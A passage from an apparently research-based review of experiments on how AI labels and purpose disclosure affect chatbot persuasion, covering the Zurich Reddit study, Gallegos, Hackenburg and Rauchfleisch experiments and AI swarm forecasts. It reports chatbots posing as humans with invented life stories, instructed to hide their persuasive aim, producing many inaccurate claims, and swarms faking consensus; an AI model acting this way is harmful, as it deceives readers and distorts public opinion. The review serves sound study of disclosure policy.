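The deception only partly worked. When participants in the expert group commented on the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly thought they had spoken to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If about a third of the group was not fooled, the measured effect of the label would be about a third smaller than the real one. But excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. The experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two, but probably not one large enough to explain most of the persuasion.

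Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment with a different result. Participants with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine each described a conspiracy theory they believed about the disease. One group debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Another group debated it with the same model but thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department.

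| Group | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Control | +0.8 |
| Knew it was an AI | −7.1 |
| Thought it was a human | −12.9 |

Compared with the control group, belief fell by 13.8 points when the source was presented as human and by 7.9 points when it was identified as an AI. Knowing that the source was an AI therefore reduced the effect by about 43%. Participants also found the identified AI less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves. Ballot and colleagues had expected the identified AI to have the larger effect, because they thought people would be less defensive with a machine.

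The 43% may be too high, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. They made up about a third of the original group, and people who found the arguments unconvincing may have been more likely to doubt the speaker. In the extreme case that none of the 87 changed their minds, the average fall for the whole group would have been about 8.8 points, not much more than the 7.1 for the open AI. The excluded participants started with similar levels of belief, but that does not show how much their beliefs changed.

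Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may pay more attention to who is talking when the subject is health, because it matters more to them personally than the average conspiracy theory. They may also have become warier of AI between the two experiments. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. In both experiments, the chatbot still changed people's minds when they knew it was an AI, so the premise that most of the effect depends on mistaking the AI for a person does not hold here.

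### Guessing who the opponent is

Experimenters can also let people form their own impression of whether their opponent is an AI, and ask them about it afterwards. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did this with 900 Americans in 600 online debates. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and argued for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

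GPT-4 with personal information was the most persuasive opponent. Its odds of increasing participants' agreement with it were 81% higher than an ordinary human opponent's. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The original paper reported that personalised GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than plain GPT-4, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) retracted that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. In the Zurich experiment, too, personalised replies did only slightly better than generic ones.

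GPT-4 outperformed people in debates even though about three in four of its opponents correctly guessed that it was an AI. Only about a quarter were mistaken, so *m* is about 0.25, and even a perfect disclosure could not have removed much more than a quarter of the effect.

Participants who thought they were debating an AI also moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were debating a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher, although the confidence interval runs from 3% to 83%. Salvi and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to an AI because nobody is there to see them lose, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well. Adjusting for what participants believed about their opponent reduced the advantage of personalised GPT-4 only from 81% to 70%.

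On Reddit, *m* was probably much higher. People who sign up for an online study and meet a fluent, tireless opponent have good reason to suspect an AI. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98–99% of participants recognised a chatbot even without a label. Forum readers expect comments to be written by people, so a label would tell them something new. How much it would reduce the persuasion depends on the comment's claim and the reasons given for believing it.

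### Arguments and testimony

The Zurich write-up reproduces a discussion about whether schools should pay teachers more if their subject is in high demand. One reply, which the poster awarded a delta, argues that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would breed resentment and make colleagues less willing to work together. Readers can judge this argument by thinking about how people behave at work, and its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. They can also look up a law or study that a comment cites, though few probably do.

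The supposed shelter worker instead claimed to have seen for herself that setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people. Readers cannot check this claim, and it is evidence only if a real worker saw this happen.

Testimony is good evidence if people are much more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy harms people in shelters, which is odds of 3 to 7. If real shelter workers are five times as likely to report such harm when it exists as when it does not, one worker's report raises the odds to 15 to 7, or about 68%. A language model used to win an argument would produce the same report whether or not the harm exists, so the reader should stay at 30%.

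Identity disclosure should therefore work better against false testimony than against arguments. An AI has never worked in a shelter, so once readers know that an AI wrote the story, they can dismiss it as evidence without knowing who operates the account. In the model, *s* should be high here, as it is for a forged order.

But people may not discount the story as much as they should. In the deepfake experiments described earlier, about half of the participants who accepted that a confession was fake still relied on it. None of the chatbot experiments tested an invented life story, so we can only guess whether readers would ignore one after learning that an AI wrote it.

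An invented identity can also make people more receptive to an argument they could check. Readers can look up who owns the media companies that covered Black Lives Matter. But they may stop listening to a white critic of the movement because they suspect prejudice, and give a Black critic a fair hearing. Learning that the Black critic was invented doesn't change the facts about ownership, but it removes a reason to trust his motives.

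### Feeling heard

Some of the best-known evidence that AI labels matter comes from research on emotional support. Boissin and colleagues cite *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. As its title indicates, people can feel understood by an AI's reply, but less so when they know an AI wrote it. This is probably because people value sympathy partly for the effort somebody made to understand them. Similarly, Ballot and colleagues cite a finding that people trust medical advice less when it has an AI label.

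These results show how people value a reply, not whether it changes their opinion. Someone may feel less comforted by an AI and still accept its argument about vaccines. Feeling heard could well make people more open to persuasion, especially over months of conversation, but a study that measures only feeling heard cannot show this.

### Many accounts with one operator

The Zurich accounts posted their 1,532 comments in 1,515 different discussions, so they almost never appeared together. An operator who wanted to influence public opinion could instead simulate a crowd by having thirty accounts agree with each other in the same discussion.

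Apparent agreement persuades people partly because a conclusion that several people reach independently is more likely to be right. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim, and each independent comment in favour is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One comment should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 60%. Ten should raise it to about 98%, because the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1. If one operator arranged all ten, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, and a reader who does not know this will be far too confident.

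Agreement also shows people what others consider normal. Someone may keep quiet about an unpopular opinion, or gradually give it up, without hearing any new argument against it.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI will make it much easier to fake agreement. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, respond to events as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were often easy to spot because they posted identical text at the same time. A swarm could write something different for each community, join everyday conversations there for months and test which messages work best. Its accounts could also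 "like" one another's posts to make an opinion look popular.

The paper is a forecast by 22 researchers, not an experiment, and they describe the harms as conditional. In their main historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. But a swarm would still have to reach people who do not already agree with its message. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

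### Why labelling each account is not enough

In the first section's invented example, a hospital chain posted forty-one comments that seemed to come from different nurses. AI labels would not have revealed that one client was behind them all. Even with labels, readers could reasonably conclude that each nurse had asked a chatbot to help her express her own views. The more often ordinary people write with AI, the more natural this conclusion becomes.

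A notice on each account saying that no person is behind it would be more useful. Readers could then exclude all forty-one accounts when they estimate how many nurses object, even without knowing that one operator runs them all. To learn that, they would need every account to name its operator, or a notice from the platform linking the accounts.

Whatever the laws on bots require, an operator trying to fake a crowd has no reason to disclose that its accounts are AI or that they are connected, so the platform would have to detect the connection itself. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for patterns of activity that independent people would be unlikely to produce, and letting outsiders audit the results. Nobody would have to judge whether the comments are true. This approach would also catch a crowd of fake accounts run by human staff, which an AI label would miss.

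Detection will make mistakes in both directions. Swarms can learn to imitate the irregular habits of real people, and real people sometimes behave like a swarm, for example when a campaign group asks its members to write to a newspaper on the same day. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would help, but many people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could verify people while letting them post anonymously. Such authentication would show only that each account belonged to a different person, not that these people wrote their own comments or were unpaid.

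## Telling readers that a text was written by AI

The Zurich researchers never tested how persuasive their Reddit replies would have been with an AI label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such labels on short political arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Everyone who read about a given policy saw the same text, and only the description of its author varied, much as Hovland and Weiss had credited the same article to either Oppenheimer or *Pravda*.

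### The same message with three labels

On 1 and 2 July 2024, 1,601 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, took what they thought was a public opinion survey. Each rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of four statements: that colleges should pay athletes salaries, that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the domestic industry, or that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider. They then read a message of about 100 words in favour of the statement and rated their agreement again.

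OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote one message for each statement. Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study reproduces the prompt, in which they asked for two real expert sources of data and one real quotation. They corrected factual errors by hand. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and others that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy". The rest read only that it was "information".

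| Average, on a 0 to 100 scale | Expert AI label | Human expert label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| How accurate the message seemed | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Likelihood of sharing it | 43.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 |

The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and none of the differences between the labels was statistically significant. After adjusting for the topic and people's starting views, messages labeled as AI-written moved people 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than those with no label (−1.73 to 1.96).

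Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, or at least had not questioned it before the researchers asked, so people did not simply ignore the labels.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The AI label may still have had a real effect, even though the result was not statistically significant. The interval for the AI label compared with no label extends to a loss of 1.73 points, about 18% of the average shift. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so they could easily have missed a 1-point difference. They acknowledge that even a small difference could matter in a message that reaches millions of people.

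The comparison with no label also understates how much a label could affect the people it corrects. When the researchers asked participants who had seen no label who wrote the message, 39% thought a human had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A label would have told the 31% nothing new. The mistaken share of the audience, *m* in the first section's model, was therefore about 0.39. If the label worked only on these people and removed 18% of the total effect, it removed nearly half of the effect on them. So this comparison alone cannot rule out a fairly high *s*, the share of the effect that depends on the mistake.

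The comparison between the two labels is better for estimating *s*, because nearly everyone in one group thought the author was human and nearly everyone in the other thought it was an AI. The difference of 1.04 points is about 10% of the shift under the human label, and the interval extends to 27%. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe their label, the difference grew to 1.82 points, or about 17% (*P* = 0.063), and the lower end of the interval, −3.74, would be about 35%. But excluding these people can distort the comparison, as it may have done for Ballot and colleagues.

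Gallegos and colleagues argue that a labelling law should be judged by comparing labelled text with unlabelled text, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. On that comparison, their best estimate is that the law would have no effect.

According to the estimate in the first section, an AI label might remove between 14% and 70% of a message's immediate effect, depending on whether readers treat an AI as no particular source or as a discredited one. These readers apparently treated it as no particular source. Even attributing the message to a human expert added only 1.16 points compared with an unnamed author, about 11% of the shift, and this difference was not significant either.

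Older people were an exception, moving 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one (−5.80 to −0.46), which would be close to a third of a typical shift. The result was still significant, but barely, after a correction for multiple comparisons (*P* = 0.044). The researchers found no such effect for the other four characteristics they examined, which were party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI. The age effect needs replication before anyone relies on it.

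### Why the label may have mattered so little

The messages included material from other sources. The one about college athletes included a figure of $18.9 billion for college sports revenue, a study's estimate that an average football player was worth $178,000 a year, and a quotation from Jay Bilas, a former player who works as a television analyst. Bilas or the figures could persuade a reader who didn't trust whoever had put the message together. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that this factual style may have made the messages unusually resistant to labels, and that a label could reduce persuasion more if an AI wrote personal appeals. That would fit the distinction between arguments and testimony in the previous section.

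The choice of topics probably made it easier for the label to reduce persuasion. The researchers picked subjects on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages would have some effect for the label to reduce. In the older experiments on source credibility, a trusted name also mattered most to people without an existing attitude. But people with strong views might use an AI label as an excuse to dismiss an argument they dislike, which this experiment could not test.

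The word "expert" may have helped the AI. A label that says only "AI-generated" lacks that endorsement, and readers might take it as a warning. Two later experiments with chatbots give little sign of this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a plain AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reported no detectable difference in how people saw the system.

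The results also reflect the public and the AI of mid-2024. About 39% of the participants used a chatbot at least once a week, and 17% never did. Greater familiarity with AI could make an AI label seem more ordinary, or experience of AI's mistakes could make the label more damaging.

Other experiments on persuasion had mostly similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing their intentions. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, a trial of anti-vaping advertisements for young people, the label did not significantly affect how effective participants thought the advertisements were.

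Health messages also provide the main exceptions. Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot changed fewer minds about COVID-19 when people knew it was an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. The subject alone can't explain these results, since vaping is a health topic too. Perhaps people care more about who wrote a message when deciding whether to believe a medical fact than when judging an advertisement.

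### Labels on headlines and pictures

Labels have a more consistent effect when researchers ask people whether something is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each.

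People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, though the fall in willingness to share was less certain. The label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines written by people and by AI, so it made readers more sceptical without helping them tell true from false. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

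The AI label had a small effect, lowering ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label reading "False" lowered them by 9.33. Altay and Gilardi recommend that platforms label false AI content as false, because readers treat the two labels differently.

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi examined what readers thought the label meant. They told some participants that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished the text, and others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect with either explanation. It lowered ratings when participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about the same amount when they got no explanation. Readers apparently assume that an unexplained label means no human was involved. If a law requires the same label for a lightly edited article and a fully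 automated one, many readers will be misled about the edited article.

The wording of a label also matters for images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed social media posts to 7,579 Americans. The posts contained AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The AI disclosure alone had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

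These effects are surprisingly small. A picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event, so someone who learns that an AI made the picture should give it almost no weight. But the post also had a caption, which might be true even if the picture is fake. People may also continue to rely on something they know is fabricated, as with the deepfake warnings described earlier.

Some people do not take in the label at all. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, whether or not they were right. This is only a correlation, and people who already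 dislike an outlet may be quicker to suspect it of using AI.

### Believing a claim and being moved by an argument

A headline is usually a claim without reasons. Readers who see a headline that a company has recalled a drug can consider little more than whether this sounds plausible and who is reporting it, so anything that makes the author seem less reliable should lower their belief. An argument for paying college athletes, by contrast, includes reasons, and someone who doubts one of the figures may still think it unfair that coaches earn salaries and players do not.

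The experiments also measure different things. Some asked readers whether a text was accurate, while others asked whether they supported a policy, which also depends on their values and earlier opinions. A label can lower trust without changing that support. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that other researchers found in 13 experiments that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who had already suspected it. None of these findings shows how much less persuasive an AI would be if it were disclosed as one.

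Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked the same people both questions in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. Their 3,861 participants were a random sample of British adults, so the results are more representative than those of most label experiments. In mid-2024 they read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone regardless of need). For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

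| Effect of the label | Change | Scale | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.163 | 5 points | below 0.001 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.096 | 4 points | below 0.01 |
| Support for the policy | −0.022 | 5 points | 0.616 |

People trusted the article less when it was labelled as AI-written, and they were less curious about the policy, a basic income, but they supported it just as much. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by about 4% of the scale, whether the article gave only the policy's benefits or both sides.

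This is some of the best evidence that a label can damage a text's credibility without reducing agreement with its message. An important gap is that everyone read an article before answering the questions, so Wang and colleagues could not measure whether the article had changed anyone's opinion. If it had not, the label had no persuasion to remove. The *P* value for support also implies a margin of error wide enough to include a loss of about 2.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than a quarter of the shift that Gallegos and colleagues measured.

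The findings on belief and persuasion may conflict less than they seem. Suppose an argument persuades in proportion to how accurate people think it is, and a label lowers its accuracy rating from 64 to 60. A 10-point shift in opinion would then fall to about 9.4. Gallegos and colleagues needed about 500 people per label to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points, a fifth of that size, would take 25 times as many people, or 12,500 per label. Labels could therefore reduce persuasion slightly in every experiment without most researchers detecting it.

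But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI label in the American experiment barely affected perceived accuracy either. The rating was only 0.4 points lower than with no label. The standard errors imply a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a loss of 4 points. The word "expert" and the named sources may have protected the message's credibility.

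Familiarity with AI may also reduce the label's harm. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The explanation made the label less harmful, though they had expected the opposite. The reported figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. If growing familiarity has the same effect, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024.

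### When the label made false posts more credible

In an experiment in China, reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate eight short science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-4 had written four accurate posts and four misleading ones about food safety and disease. A red notice at the top of some posts, chosen at random, warned that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

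The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts. The published coefficients appear to imply that the rise was about 0.7 points, which would be unusually large for a label.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made people think of machines as objective, which helped false posts that sounded factual. It may also have hurt accurate posts by making them seem to lack the human expertise and warmth that people expect from a good explanation. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the Western countries where most of this research takes place. In line with this, the false posts about food gained less credibility among people with negative attitudes towards AI, but this was not true of the posts about disease.

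A simpler explanation may be that the notice merely made people less sure of their own judgement, which would push their ratings of both accurate and false posts towards the middle of the scale. In a pretest, the researchers had kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the accurate posts had more room to fall and the false ones more room to rise.

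The finding rests on only four false posts and has not been replicated, so it does not outweigh the larger experiments in which labels lowered belief in false headlines and images. But it is a reason to test labels outside Europe and America before assuming they work the same way everywhere. In a country where many people consider AI more objective than human writers, disclosing that AI wrote a text could help a propagandist.

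### What labels do to everything else

No platform can find and label all AI content, so labels also affect how people see unlabelled posts. Suppose that 50 of 100 images are AI-generated and the platform labels 30 of those 50. Of the 70 unlabelled images, 20 (29%) are AI-generated. A viewer who knows that the platform uses labels is right to be more confident that an unlabelled image is a photograph. But the viewer will also be more confident about the 20 AI images that the platform missed, which are likely to include the ones whose makers tried hardest to avoid detection.

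Viewers make a further mistake if they conclude that the post is true. A real photograph can come from another country or year, and the caption can be a lie. When some claims carry fact-check warnings, people are more inclined to believe the claims without them, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to a review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

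Recent experiments found something similar with AI labels on images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts to people in Germany. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

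The spillover is only a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect, but it can outweigh that effect because unlabelled posts are usually far more common. If one image in ten carries a label, the labels lower average perceived authenticity by 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.027, and the spillover raises it by 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.049. On average, people would then trust the images slightly more than if there were no labels. This assumes that the spillover is just as strong when labels are rare, which is doubtful because people may hardly notice them.

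Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether the spillover extends from pictures to claims. They showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States and asked whether they believed each one. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that did not.

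| | AI-generated image | Human-made image |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Believed less | No significant change |
| False claim | Believed less | Believed more |

Labels modestly increased how often participants rejected false claims with AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as one that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Even so, about three-quarters of them wanted such labels on real platforms.

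Altay and Gilardi found no spillover in either of their experiments with headlines. Text may be different, since few people think of a headline as authentic in the way a photograph is. But their experiments could not have detected a spillover as small as the German one. In the second, the labels lowered ratings of AI headlines by about 0.11 points on a 6-point scale, so a spillover a fifth as large would be about 0.02. They estimated that ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11.

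AI labels may also be more damaging when only some content is labelled. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb host profiles as written by a person or by an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing both kinds. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result for headlines, where an AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label and by 3.63 when they saw both AI and human labels.

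Gallegos and colleagues showed each person only one message, so no one could compare labelled and unlabelled messages. On a social media feed, where people can see both, an AI label might reduce a message's persuasiveness more than it did in their experiment, and might make the unlabelled messages around it more persuasive.

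## Telling chatbot users what the chatbot is trying to do

An AI label informs only people who do not already know that they are dealing with an AI. Most chatbot users do know, but the chatbot can still change their political opinions more than a written message would. They may not know that someone has instructed it to change their opinions. Purpose disclosure would tell them, and an experiment from the summer of 2026 compared it directly with an AI label.

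### Why chatbots persuade people who know what they are

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or about nine minutes.

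The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
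| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Personalisation, which has caused much of the worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point, while facts added a lot more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions. This evidence is partly correlational, because an instruction to use facts can also change a chatbot's tone or make it sound more expert. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the user's moral values or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling the model to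 be as persuasive as it could.

Like the checkable arguments on Reddit, these facts can persuade people no matter who reports them. But few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so the source still matters somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. A later paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

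The extra facts were often wrong. An AI model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of the claims these chatbots made were inaccurate.

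The false claims probably did not cause the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Perhaps a chatbot that has to keep producing factual claims runs out of accurate ones and starts making false ones.

### A known speaker with a hidden aim

Hackenburg and colleagues report telling participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI model. They instructed the model not to reveal that its goal was to persuade participants. Participants therefore received some disclosure of the AI's identity but none of its purpose.

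Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, misled participants about the purpose of the conversations. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI, that it was "neutral and non-judgemental", and that the aim was to see how humans and AI interact. In one example, the chatbot offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome".

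Participants learned about the chatbot's instructions only in the debriefing, though some presumably worked out from its messages that it was trying to persuade them. A press release carried by Nature Asia (2025) says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but this conflicts with the procedure that Lin and colleagues describe.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that the chatbots moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the candidate the chatbot supported. That effect was smaller than on the British policy issues but larger than that of the average political advertisement. About a third of it remained a month later. The effects reached double digits on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

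Using facts also made the chatbot more persuasive in some of these conversations. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence, the rise was 2.5 points. Avoiding facts made no significant difference to vote intentions when the chatbot argued for his opponent, Mark Carney.

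Both studies are good evidence that AI can persuade people who know it is AI. But neither had a group of participants who knew the chatbot's instructions, so neither could measure how much of the effect depended on hiding them.

### One chatbot and three groups

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added such a group in July 2026. They recruited 1,500 UK adults and chose 60 positions from the list that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, favouring those on which people had changed their minds most. The chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra. They gave it the instructions that had worked best in the earlier experiments, which were to persuade the user with facts and evidence and not to say that persuasion was the goal. They presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy".

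One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another group first spent at least ten seconds on a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". This group also saw a banner above and below the chat repeating that the partner was an AI.

The remaining group saw the same card with a longer text. It warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and said that the chatbot had been instructed not to mention this. The card also quoted the instructions word for word and listed the facts, data and expert opinions that the chatbot would use. The banner repeated the warning throughout the conversation. The chatbot's server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

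| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot persuaded people. Also telling them the chatbot's aim cut its persuasive effect roughly in half. After adjusting for the policy and people's starting views, those who were told the aim moved 6.83 points less than those who saw only the label (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

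### What the equivalence test ruled out

An equivalence test shows whether the data are precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter, which a non-significant result alone cannot show. Researchers decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points in either direction.

The researchers then tested separately whether the label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points and whether it increased persuasion by at least 3.7 points. If the data make both implausible, they treat the label and no-disclosure groups as practically equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3.7 and +3.7. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is well within that range.

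The limit of 3.7 points was fairly generous. It is 29% of the 12.6-point rise without a disclosure, and many people would consider a label worthwhile if it removed a quarter of a chatbot's influence. But the interval was much narrower than the limit, so a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16% of the effect, is unlikely.

The participants had not overlooked the label either, since 97.8% of the group that saw only the label remembered it afterwards.

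### Why the label had almost nothing to correct

Almost everyone recognised the chatbot without being told, probably because its replies were polished and full of facts. Nearly 30% of the people who had seen no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

The mistaken share of the audience, *m* in the first section's model, was therefore at most about 0.02. Even if the message persuaded these people only because of their mistake, a perfect label could have removed at most about 2% of the persuasion, or a quarter of a point. The experiment's margin of error was about eight times as large.

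The result is strong evidence that an AI label does little on a chatbot that everyone recognises. It provides no estimate of *s*, the share of the effect that depends on the mistake, because almost nobody made the mistake. The experiment therefore does not support the argument that labels would not have mattered in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their findings do not settle whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

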